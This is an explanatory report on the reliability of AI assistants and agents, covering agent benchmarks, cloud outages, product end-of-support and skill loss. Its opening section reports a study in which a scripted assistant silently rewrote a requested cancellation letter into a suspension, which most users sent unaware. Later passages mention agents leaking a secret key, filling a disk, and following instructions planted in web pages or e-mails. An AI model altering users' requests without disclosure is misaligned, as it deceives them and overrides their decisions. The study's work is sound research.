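For the third study, Yang recruited 360 American adults and gave each an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. Participants worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to invest. The lead investor then pulled out, and every participant chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had written the assistant's replies in advance and randomly assigned each participant to one of six.

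| Assistant's reply | People | Sent any letter | Sent the cancellation | Wanted only to suspend, when asked at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 60 | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the user's earlier reasons | 62 | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Questioned the decision without citing them | 60 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Offered its view and let the user decline to hear it | 61 | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |
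| Openly resisted, citing the earlier letter | 57 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, with nothing to mark the change | 60 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |

In the last group, 45 of the 60 people sent a letter that did something other than what they had asked for, even though the whole letter was on their screen. Their ratings of how likely the assistant was to have questioned their decision were no higher than those of people who had received the correct letter.

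The 75% does not measure how many people were deceived. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said they wanted to suspend the investment, but Yang asked only after they had sent it. They may have noticed the change and liked it, or adjusted their answer to fit what they had done. In the group that received the correct letter, 43.3% also ended up preferring suspension, so participants' decisions about imaginary money were often not firm. The clearest cases of deception are the 11 people, or 18% of the group, who sent the suspension letter and still said they wanted to cancel.

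The third study used scripted replies, so it shows how people respond to an altered letter, not how often assistants produce one. Participants could not edit the letter themselves, and if they asked only for a change of tone, the new version kept the suspension. The second study measured real models, but in conversations Yang designed to create a conflict. None of the assistants operated an app or used memory from earlier sessions. The problem could be worse with an agent that sends the letter itself, because the user would have no chance to read it first, but Yang did not test this.

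### The arithmetic of a 20-step task

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to finish a task and each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so even with a 2% error rate per step, the agent would fail about one task in three.

The calculation assumes that every mistake is final. If an agent notices and repairs some of its mistakes, the chance of success becomes (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ, where e is the chance of an error at each step, r is the share of errors the agent repairs and n is the number of steps. With e at 2%, repairs make a large difference:

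| Share of errors repaired | 20 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.2% |
| Half | 82% | 5% |
| 90% | 96% | 55% |

Errors are also rarely independent. An agent may handle most apps well and one app badly. Suppose it succeeds at 99.5% of steps in nine tasks out of ten, but only 84.5% of steps in the tenth. The average is still 98% a step, but the agent now completes about 82% of tasks instead of 67%. Failures are concentrated in the tasks it handles badly, which it almost never completes. This is better for users on average, and easier to plan around once they know which tasks to avoid.

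A second try would raise the 67% to 89% if failures were independent, but correlated failures make retrying less useful. An agent that failed because it misread an unfamiliar menu will probably misread it again. An agent that checks its own work can also approve a mistake because it still has the misunderstanding that caused it. Retrying is also unsafe after a message has been sent or a file deleted.

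### Finished tasks and partial credit

Agents now do well on short tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results as of August 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best entry at 90.2%. These tasks typically take a person about two minutes.

*OSWorld 2.0* tests agents on 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, an expense claim, the agent has to follow a guide, match receipts to bank records, respond to an e-mail that arrives midway and ask the user about an inconsistency. Each task has about 27 checks. The paper reports a full completion score, which counts only the tasks in which the agent passed every check, and a partial score, which gives credit for each check passed.

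| System | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular, which helped create the test |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The last two rows come from Steel, which keeps a leaderboard of agent results. They suggest rapid progress since June 2026, but the companies tested their own products, and because of Anthropic's changes, its figures are not directly comparable with the others. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes a task, from a simulation on a subset of the tasks. This is also a partial score, so it does not mean that Astra finished nearly three-quarters of that subset.

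GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 fully completed noticeably more tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses full completion for its chart. Full completion is the better guide for someone who wants to hand over a job and leave, while the partial score is more useful for someone who will check and finish the work, provided the agent has not done anything hard to reverse.

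The results are consistent with small error rates compounding over long tasks. When Claude Opus 4.7 took one action at a time, it averaged 318 steps and completed 13.9% of tasks. If all steps were alike and independent, that would imply a success rate of about 99.4% per step, counting repaired mistakes as successes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. The agents used less than 7% of their effort on detecting and repairing mistakes, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

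Benchmarks can also be unfair to agents. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five older benchmarks had recorded as failures. The agent had completed the task in 16 of them, and the task was broken in another 7, so 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. The audit didn't check recorded successes, so it doesn't measure how many of those were wrong. Among the 122 genuine failures, poor planning and poor checking were more common than clicking the wrong thing.

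Smart home assistants have been tested less thoroughly. *HomeBench* (Silin Li and colleagues, 2025) includes requests that a home cannot carry out, such as one for a device it does not have. When a request combined several operations and all were impossible, GPT-4o handled none correctly. That model dates from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but the result suggests that home assistants should also be tested on impossible requests. In 2025, reviewers found Alexa+ and its rivals unreliable with lights and appliances even when the requests were ordinary.

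### Changes and modes the user does not notice

An agent can complete a task and still cause damage that a user who checks only the requested result would miss. In one run of *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent uploaded a software project as asked, but included a file containing a secret access key. In another, an agent found that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk.

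According to Infobae, Google warns on its help page that Gemini on the Mac may permanently delete files or share them with others, although Google designed it to ask first. Gemini makes temporary copies of the files it changes, but Google deletes them after 24 hours or when the user starts another task, so someone who discovers an altered spreadsheet the following week has no copy to restore. Nor do the copies help if Gemini has shared a file with the wrong person. TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac* is therefore too reassuring when it tells readers that the copies mean they need not worry about mistakes.

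A user who watches an agent work may still misjudge what it is doing. Aviation researchers call this mode confusion. The same autopilot setting can mean different things in different modes. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew might have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent. Airbus later changed the display to make the two settings easier to tell apart. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued that pilots find modes harder to follow when the automation can change them without a direct command.

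Agents create similar conditions in homes and offices. Gemini works in the background, so the user's screen looks the same whether it is working, waiting for approval or finished. Someone who thinks it has finished may edit a file that it is still changing. Scheduled tasks are harder still to follow. Google warns in *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* that users who are offline when a scheduled action runs may be unable to stop it, and advises against scheduling anything important or sensitive. The owner of the linked Hue lamps and Nest thermostat had similar trouble finding out which mode was responsible.

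The comparison with aviation has limits. Pilots may have only seconds to correct a mistake, while most office errors can wait. But pilots train on a fixed list of modes and can see the current one on a display. A person at home gets no training, and an agent that interprets ordinary language has no complete list of behaviours to learn. The most direct lesson from aviation is to display what the automation is doing. Apple plans to do part of this in macOS 27.3, which will show an indicator when one app is controlling another.

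An agent may also follow instructions that outsiders have put in web pages, e-mails or shared documents, as if they came from the user. Google offers developers a check that looks for such instructions in screenshots, but they have to turn it on. The risk is one reason to require approval before payments and other serious actions. An agent that has access to only a few folders can also do less harm if it follows the wrong instruction.

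### Several people in one home

A home assistant may receive reasonable requests that conflict, such as when one person wants the bedroom at 17 degrees and another wants 21. If the assistant obeys the latest request, the last person to speak sets the temperature. If it obeys the account holder, the other person loses a choice that an ordinary thermostat would have given them. An assistant that learns a household's habits may settle on the preferences of the person who uses it most, without anyone having agreed to this.

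Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner studied 18 people in shared smart homes for *Who's In Control?* (2019), using interviews and short questions during daily life. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. Most participants had brought the devices home themselves, so the study probably offers less evidence of how the other people in the home feel about the arrangement.

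The study predates agents that handle a family's messages and plans. Google has begun testing one called CC, which organises family matters across e-mail, calendars, chats and tasks, according to UA.News' *Google lets Gemini control apps on Mac*. If one parent asks such an agent to accept an invitation and the other wants that evening free, the agent can complete the task correctly and still produce the wrong outcome for the household. Computer tests with a single user cannot detect this failure.

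### More control for people with disabilities

Assistants let some people do things they could not otherwise do alone. *"Accessibility Came by Accident"* (2018), by Alisha Pradhan, Kanika Mehta and Leah Findlater, draws on 346 Amazon Echo reviews that described use by people with disabilities, and on interviews with 16 people with visual impairments who used home assistants. The researchers found people with a wide range of disabilities using the Echo, sometimes for unexpected purposes such as speech therapy. The evidence shows benefits but not how common they are, since the reviews and interviews may leave out people who tried the device and gave up. People whose speech the software recognises poorly may benefit much less.

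Agents that control the screen could extend these benefits, because many apps work badly with screen readers and an agent can operate them before the developer fixes them. But blind users may find it harder to check the agent's work. Gemini's live preview is of little use to someone who cannot see it, so blind users need a spoken or written account of what the agent did and what choices it made.

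In a field study by Yi-Hao Peng and colleagues (*Morae*, 2025), a participant with a visual impairment asked an agent to buy the cheapest sparkling water. Several products had the same price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the other flavours or better ratings. The researchers then built an agent that pauses at such choices and asks the user. Blind and low-vision participants completed more tasks with it than with other agents, including OpenAI's Operator, and ended up with options closer to what they wanted.

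## Dependence on the maker's servers and support

An agent cannot buy sparkling water for its user if it loses contact with the server that runs its model, even if it has learned to ask which one the user wants. A tethered device in perfect condition can stop working because of a fault in another country. It can also lose functions when its maker changes or closes a service.

### What runs on the device

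Even a cheap device can detect a wake word, count down a timer, follow a stored schedule and respond to its own buttons. A thermostat can measure the room's temperature and switch the boiler on or off without a server. Makers usually run the heavier work on servers, including open-ended speech recognition, the language model, user accounts and the routines that link products from different companies.

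Language models run on servers mainly because of their size. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, have to fit in memory while it works. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 500 gigabytes of memory, while a good phone has 8 to 16. So when a maker adds a large model to a task that used to run entirely on the device, the task now needs a connection to a server. People have used Notepad without an internet connection since the 1980s, but on most PCs its new Writing Tools send the text to Microsoft's servers.

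The change is smaller for voice assistants. Alexa and Google Assistant already sent speech to servers before they used large language models, so the new models replaced or joined an existing remote service.

An assistant that looks like one service may also be several that fail separately. Rao (2026) reports in *Irritating Google Home bug refuses to answer your basic questions* that in September 2026 some Google Home owners could still use timers and get sports scores, but got an error when they asked for a recipe. Sports scores come from the internet, so these speakers had not simply lost their connection. At least two of the people affected were using the older Assistant, and Rao found no confirmed case among users of its Gemini replacement.

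### How small failures add up

Suppose a spoken request to a thermostat needs a home router, an internet line and a model service, each of which works 99.5% of the time, and a device cloud that works 99.9% of the time. These figures are invented but not pessimistic. If the four parts fail independently, the chance that all of them work at a given moment is 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.999, or about 98.4%. The request would therefore fail during about 139 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or nearly six days.

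Other ways of setting the same thermostat need fewer of these parts:

| Method | Parts that must work | Hours of failure a year |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, through a language model on a server | Router, internet line, model service, device cloud | 139 |
| The maker's phone app | Router, internet line, device cloud | 96 |
| A command that stays inside the home | Router | 44 |
| The dial on the thermostat | None of the four | 0 |

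The language model accounts for the 43-hour difference between the first two rows. The phone app is a partial fallback, because it works when only the model service is down but needs everything else that voice control needs. The dial is a full manual fallback, so the owner can still set the heating throughout the 139 hours when voice control fails.

That holds only for an owner who can reach and use the dial. For someone who cannot get out of bed, the figure is still 139 hours. The failure of voice control therefore does the most harm to the people who benefit most from having it.

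In practice the parts do not fail independently. The model service and the device cloud may rent computers from the same company and go down together. This overlap slightly reduces total downtime but makes backups less useful. A household that keeps a second assistant as a backup gains little if both run in the same data centre.

The yearly total also doesn't show how the failures are spread. A user might barely notice 139 hours made up of half-minute interruptions, since repeating the request would usually work, but a single failure of that length would leave them without the service for almost six days.

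### Amazon Web Services and the Eight Sleep beds

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and databases to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, services in its Northern Virginia region failed for about fourteen and a half hours. A service with 99.9% availability can be down for just under nine hours a year, so this outage used more than a year and a half of that allowance.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the automatic system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Two copies of a program were updating the same address record. One was running unusually late and wrote an old version over a newer one. The other then deleted the old version because it was out of date. This left the record empty, and staff had to repair it by hand.

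Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours because the systems that start new servers had built up a backlog they could not clear. AWS had no established procedure for that situation. Servers that were already running stayed healthy.

Downdetector, a website that collects fault reports, received more than 11 million reports about over 2,500 companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). People said that products including Amazon's own Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers had stopped working.

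The AWS outage also disrupted beds that use Eight Sleep's Pod, a mattress cover costing about $2,000 or more that heats and cools each side of the bed. An optional base raises and lowers the sleeper. Owners control the Pod through an app that depended on AWS. Some found the heat turned all the way up or could not recline from a sitting position, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*, and one woman unplugged her bed. BNN Bloomberg (2025) quoted a post from another user who said one side of the bed had set itself to 110°F and would not turn down. Someone else could not change the morning's alarm. The day after the outage, Eight Sleep reported that all its systems had recovered.

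Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised and promised to make the Pod outage-proof, and the company began releasing a new mode on the same Tuesday. Eight Sleep explains in *Making the Pod outage-proof* that the app now switches automatically to Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, when the cloud or the home Wi-Fi is down. Owners can then turn the Pod on or off, change the temperature, flatten the base, stop sounds, and dismiss or snooze alarms. The Pod stores its data and sends it later for processing by Autopilot, which adjusts the bed automatically.

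This is a good fallback, because it keeps the functions people need at night and gives up only the automatic adjustment. The quick fix also shows that the beds did not need a distant server to change their temperature, since the Pods already had the radio and the company wrote the first version of the software in about a day. The company had a warning in June of the same year, when Futurism reported on an owner who could not sleep because of a server failure at Eight Sleep.

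AWS switched off the faulty address system worldwide until it could fix it, and promised more tests and limits on how much capacity its systems can remove automatically. Those changes make the same fault less likely to recur, but they don't help a product that cannot work during an outage. Some effects lasted for weeks after the outage ended. On 14 November, the speaker maker Sonos posted a notice, *Alexa AWS October 20 Outage* (2025), telling customers that their speakers might have disconnected from Alexa and how to reconnect them. Sonos marked the problem as resolved on 5 December.

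### Alexa, Ring and Google Home in the summer of 2026

On 23 July 2026, Alexa failed for about an hour, starting around 11:30 a.m. Pacific time. Tom's Guide's *Amazon Alexa was down* (2026) quotes one owner whose speaker lit up when asked to turn on the lights or report the weather, but then did nothing. The light came from the part of Alexa that runs on the device, which was working normally. Ring cameras still detected visitors, but one of the site's journalists found that his Alexa speakers announced them late or not at all. Some users said only their older speakers had failed. Downdetector received just over 2,000 reports, far fewer than during the October outage.

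Tom's Guide could not establish the cause and reported no change by Amazon afterwards. An hour without music or weather reports does little harm, but an hour's delay in learning that someone is at the door could matter more. The delay is also harder to notice, because the owner hears nothing whether the alert is late or no one has come.

Google's outage was longer. From the night of 17 August until the early afternoon of 18 August, US Eastern time, Google Home and Nest speakers and displays failed to respond to commands in several countries. The outage lasted close to 12 hours for some users, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google Home devices should now be up and running again*. Displays froze on a white or loading screen, and routines did not run. When a journalist at Android Central asked his speaker to turn off the television before bed, the first attempt failed and the second took about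 30 seconds, according to the site's *Google Home outage left Nest devices stuck and unresponsive*.

Schenck and his colleagues could still control devices from the Home app on their phones, but International Business Times Australia's *Google Nest and Home Devices Down?* mentions users whose app could not control their devices either. The invented figures above had the same pattern, in which the app worked as a fallback in some failures and failed too in others. One person quoted in Hindustan Times' *Why is Google Home not working?* had lost both the lights and a wake-up alarm. A fallback can replace a missing alarm only if the owner knows about the failure before going to sleep.

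Many owners restarted their devices and routers, and some erased all their settings with a factory reset, which often did not help. They might have waited if they had known where the fault was, but Google has no status page for Home devices, according to Phonandroid's *Panne Google Home et Nest* (2026). Google later confirmed on Reddit that it had "resolved an issue" and apologised, but gave no cause and announced no changes to the products. AWS, by contrast, commits to publishing the causes of major failures and the steps it has taken. Its customers are mostly businesses, which can move their spending elsewhere and have to explain failures to their own customers.

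Google had other faults like these. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Home devices not listening to you today?* that on 30 June users in Canada and the United States waited up to a minute for replies or received none. Press reports can't be used to compare the assistants' reliability, because journalists write about failures and not about ordinary days. Downdetector's figures can't be used for this either, because they count the people who complain.

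### Changes after the sale

Tethering also lets a maker remove a function deliberately, whereas an outage is an accident that the maker wants to end as much as its customers do.

On 28 March 2025 Amazon removed a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" from the three Echo models that offered it (the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15). With the setting on, the device turned speech into text itself and sent Amazon only the text. The setting had been available only in the United States and in English. Amazon told customers by e-mail that it was adding generative AI features that relied on the processing power of its cloud. Customers could still tell Amazon not to keep recordings after processing them, but this disabled Voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise who is speaking.

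Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of customers had used the setting, which is a fair reason to doubt that many people missed it. But most Echo owners had devices that never offered it, and it was off by default on the rest, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people would have wanted it. Someone who had bought an Echo Dot because it could keep recordings at home could not keep that function, even though the speaker still had the hardware for it.

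Even with the setting on, Alexa could not work offline because the text still went to Amazon. Removing it took away a choice about personal data but did not make Alexa more vulnerable to outages.

In a letter to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, the consumer organisations Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG (2024) collected similar cases from before the current wave of AI products. Happiest Baby sold the Snoo, a motorised bassinet, for $1,695. In July 2024 it moved some of the functions it had advertised, including sleep tracking and a weaning mode, into a $19.99 monthly subscription. Existing owners kept these functions for free, but people who bought a used Snoo had to pay for them. Parents need a bassinet for only a few months, so many resell it, and the change let the company earn money from those resales.

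Sometimes a feature stops working because of a dispute or a decision between companies. Chamberlain, which makes the MyQ garage door opener, stopped letting outside companies connect to it, so the opener no longer worked with several home systems. Oral-B sold a $230 toothbrush with "Alexa Built In" printed on the box, then closed the app that connected it to Alexa in February 2024. Toothbrushes that were already connected kept working until they lost their Wi-Fi settings, so an owner who changed routers would have found out only then.

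The letter calls for regulation and presents only cases that support that call. Makers also correct faults and add functions after the sale. Alexa+, for example, reached many Echo speakers that their owners had bought years earlier. These updates arrive through the same channel as the changes the letter describes, and owners usually cannot accept one kind and refuse the other.

### When the maker closes the service

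End of support is when a maker stops updating a product or running the services it needs. How much of the product still works afterwards depends on how much of it ran on the device.

The Humane AI Pin lost almost all its functions when it stopped connecting to its maker's servers. The pin was a small computer worn on clothing that answered spoken questions, made calls and projected text onto the wearer's palm. Humane launched it in April 2024 for $699, plus $24 a month. On 18 February 2025, the company announced that it was selling most of its assets to HP for $116 million and that the pins would stop connecting to its servers ten days later. After that, they could no longer make calls, send messages or answer questions. Humane told owners that functions such as checking the battery level would still work. It offered refunds only to people whose pins had shipped within the previous 90 days.

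Moxie was a $799 robot that talked with children to help them practise social skills. Its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after an investor withdrew. Moxie used a language model on a server to talk, so it would lose its main function when Embodied stopped paying for that service. The company then released OpenMoxie, software that lets owners run a replacement server on a home computer. This left parents much better off than Humane's customers, but only if they had some technical skill, and the robot still needed an outside company's language model to talk.

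Both products came from young companies in financial trouble, and neither company had a cheap way to keep operating. The AI Pin was discontinued even though its owners paid a subscription. Buying from a new company is risky with any technology, but a conventional toy robot still works after its manufacturer goes bankrupt.

On 25 October 2025, Google ended support for the first two generations of Nest thermostats, from 2011 and 2012, and for a European version from 2014. Owners could no longer adjust them by phone or through an assistant, and Google stopped issuing updates. They could still set the temperature and change the schedule on the thermostat itself. Google gave six months' notice and offered discounts on newer models.

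The Nest thermostats kept their core function because they had their own controls and did the essential work themselves. Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG approve of ecobee for the same reason. Ecobee supported its first thermostats for 16 years, and when it stopped, it assured owners that the thermostats would still control the heating. But remote control may be the core function for some owners, such as someone who manages the heating for an elderly parent in another town.

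### What buyers can find out in advance

Whether a product gets two years of support or sixteen matters a great deal to buyers, but few can find out before they pay. The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports how easily a shopper could find this information. In September and October 2024, FTC staff examined 184 connected products in 64 categories, from light bulbs and toothbrushes to hearing aids and blood glucose monitors. They chose most of them from products that PCMag and Consumer Reports had tested, and excluded cars, desktop computers, laptops and tablets.

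For each of the 184 products, staff spent up to three minutes looking on the maker's product page for a support period or end date. They found one for 21 products (11.4%). They then spent up to three minutes searching Google and found the information for 60 products, including 43 for which they had found nothing on the product page. Together, the two methods found it for 64 products, leaving 120 without an answer. For 30 of the 43, the information was on the maker's own website, often in the help pages.

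Not all of the 21 were informative. Staff counted phrases such as "lifetime technical support" as disclosures. Two product pages promised "lifetime" support, but elsewhere on the makers' sites, one product had a support end date in 2028 and the other had stopped getting security updates in 2021. For another product, Google's AI Overview listed "3-6 months" of software support, but staff followed the link and found that the figure was the battery life.

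The study has several limits:

- Staff did not draw a random sample. Products that reviewers recommend may come from better-organised companies, so the share for all connected products could be lower than 11.4%.
- They did not open manuals, warranties or terms of use linked from the product page. A patient buyer might find more.
- They counted each product once, however many people buy it.
- They measured disclosure. A company that promises nothing may still provide updates for ten years.

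None of these seriously weakens the finding about product pages, which is where most people look. But the study covered connected products in general, so its results don't show whether those with AI are better or worse. Products with AI often have running costs that a light bulb does not, so buyers have more reason to want a support end date for them.

Consumer Reports' *The Hidden Lifespan of Smart Devices*, published that September, found a similar result in a smaller count. Only 3 of 21 large appliance brands told buyers how long they would provide updates, and none promised more than five years. Consumer Reports' research found that people expect a large appliance to last ten years. Both counts are now two years old and describe the American market. Britain has required makers to state a minimum period for security updates since April 2024, so buyers there may find this information more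 often.

### Why makers use servers, and what devices can now do alone

Security gives makers a good reason to keep products connected. A company can fix a newly found weakness in its server for everyone within hours, while a device that never connects keeps its flaws permanently. Security can also justify cutting off old products. In November 2024, according to Consumer Reports, D-Link urged owners of four routers to stop using them because a researcher had found a critical weakness and the company no longer updated those models. Earlier that year, the US Department of Justice disrupted a Chinese hacking operation that exploited Cisco and Netgear routers that their makers no longer supported.

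This argument supports disconnecting an old thermostat from the internet, but not disabling its dial, which can't be attacked remotely. When Google disconnected old Nest thermostats, it left the dials working.

Cost is a harder problem. If an owner makes 20 requests a day and each costs the maker a fifth of a cent in computing, the total is $14.60 a year, or $146 over ten years, for a speaker that may have sold once for $100. These figures are invented too, and the price of computing tends to fall, but a maker that sells a device once and pays to run it every day must either cover the cost through subscriptions, advertising or shopping, or close the service. Moving some of the work onto the device would reduce both this cost and the dependence on the maker's servers.

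More work can move onto the user's device than makers' reliance on servers suggests. Since 2021 many iPhones have been able to recognise speech and carry out simple requests, such as setting an alarm or opening an app, without a connection. Amazon's withdrawn setting did the speech recognition part on a small speaker. In 2025 Apple said the language model that runs on its phones had about 3 billion parameters, compressed to 2 bits each. By the earlier arithmetic, that takes up about 0.75 gigabytes, compared with 500 for the trillion-parameter model. The same year Apple let outside developers use the model in their apps without a connection or a charge for each request. Google offers a small model called Gemini Nano on some Android phones, and Microsoft has begun to give Notepad a local model on PCs with a suitable AI chip.

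A model of this size can shorten a message or work out that "it's dark in here" is about the lights. Apple warned that its model was not meant for general knowledge, and small models are much weaker at the long, multi-step tasks that agents attempt. A speaker also has less memory than a phone. Makers therefore have a sound case that good models are too large for the device when an agent has to prepare an expense claim, but the case is weak for simple commands such as dimming a lamp. A product can run a small model on the device for everyday commands and use a server for the rest. Some home-control systems already process everyday commands without sending them outside the house.

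A local model does not remove every dependence on the maker. If a lamp's maker accepts commands only through its device cloud, a speaker that interprets the request locally still needs the internet to carry it out. The maker can also change or withdraw a local model in an update, as Amazon did with local speech recognition. Older devices often cannot run a local model. Apple Intelligence needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro, so the owner of an earlier phone who wants AI that works offline has to buy a new one.

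## Loss of skill and judgement through routine use

The dial on a thermostat is a good fallback because almost anyone can turn it, but for many other tasks the fallback is a person who still knows how to do the work. A driver whose navigation app fails has to find the way, and a programmer whose coding assistant fails has to read the program. If people lose these skills because a tool does the work every day, the same outage does more harm after ten years of use than after one.

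### Three kinds of dependence

People use the word "dependence" for at least three things, and each needs a different measurement.

| | Example with a navigation app | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill loss | A driver who once knew the way across town now gets lost without the app. | Testing the same people without the tool before and after a period of use, alongside similar people who never used it. |
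| Over-reliance | A driver follows the app into a road that is visibly closed. | Giving people some wrong outputs at random and comparing their accuracy with that of people who have no tool. |
| Reluctance to act unaided | A driver knows the way but won't set off without the app. | Letting people choose whether to use the tool when it saves them nothing, and testing separately whether they can manage without it. |

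Loss of skill and loss of judgement can occur separately. Someone who has just moved to a city has no local knowledge to lose but may still follow a navigation app into a closed road. Preferring the tool is not a problem in itself, for example when a driver who could find the way without the app uses it to save effort.

Beginners who use AI may never acquire a skill, so studies of learners measure something slightly different from skill loss. The practical result is similar, because in both cases the user cannot take over when the tool fails.

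*From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) analysed essays by 49 students at three Swiss schools and found that 39 linked reliance on AI to reduced thinking. The essays show that students worry about this effect, but they do not establish whether it occurs, because they do not measure anyone's thinking.

### Bainbridge on automation and practice

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied people running industrial plants, set out the classic argument about skill and automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable. They then leave those same operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge saw several problems with this arrangement:

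1. Operators who only watch get no practice. Their manual skills fade, and they find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use.
2. They have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running does.
3. They may not know what state the process is in, because people cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens.
4. The first operators of an automated plant learned the job by running it by hand. Their successors never do, so a plant can lose its human backup years after the automation seemed to have proved itself.

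Better automation gives operators fewer chances to practise, so Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training. She suggested simulators, or letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. People who let an assistant write their letters have no such scheduled practice.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested how well 16 airline pilots had kept their flying skills, using a Boeing 747 simulator. Most of the pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that automation normally does, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Sixteen pilots are too few to establish a general rule, but if mental skills do fade sooner than manual ones, that matters for AI assistants, which mostly take over mental work.

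### Colonoscopy without AI, before and after

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when doctors who have regularly used such software work without it.

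Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. After that, they chose at random which colonoscopies would use it, according to the science news service Scimex. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI between September 2021 and March 2022, 795 from before the introduction and 648 from after it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. In an analysis that also accounted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the doctors began using AI.

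Few studies come as close to measuring skill loss directly, because the researchers observed experienced doctors treating real patients without the tool. But they had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so another change that winter, such as in workload or the kind of patients, could explain the fall. The random assignment does not solve this, because it determined which patients got AI after the introduction, not when each centre introduced it.

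It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. Someone who has done 2,000 colonoscopies is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to software pointing things out. Budzyń and colleagues themselves describe a possible effect on the doctors' behaviour. Patients are equally badly off either way, but a doctor who has become less attentive might recover quickly after a warning, while one who has lost the skill needs retraining. The data end in March 2022, so they do not show whether detection recovered.

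The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, calls the results of Okumura and colleagues' study of AI-assisted colonoscopy a reassuring signal. Because the evidence is mixed, the Polish figure is a good reason for hospitals to monitor how well their doctors do without AI, but not a forecast of what each hospital will find.

### Learning mathematics and programming with AI

Skill loss in experienced people may take months or years, which makes it hard to study in a randomised trial. Trials with learners are easier to run, and Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published one in 2025, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with either an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version that teachers had set up to give hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes.

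During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. Everyone then took an exam without help. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the pupils without AI.

Bastani and colleagues assigned the methods at random, so this is strong evidence that the ordinary chatbot caused the lower exam scores, though it comes from one school, one subject and a few practice sessions. Pupils who used the hint-giving version more than doubled their practice scores but then did no better in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both groups.

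*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar trial with adults. The 52 participants wrote Python programs at least once a week and had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The quiz gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, and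 Shen and Tamkin think this is probably why they learned more.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
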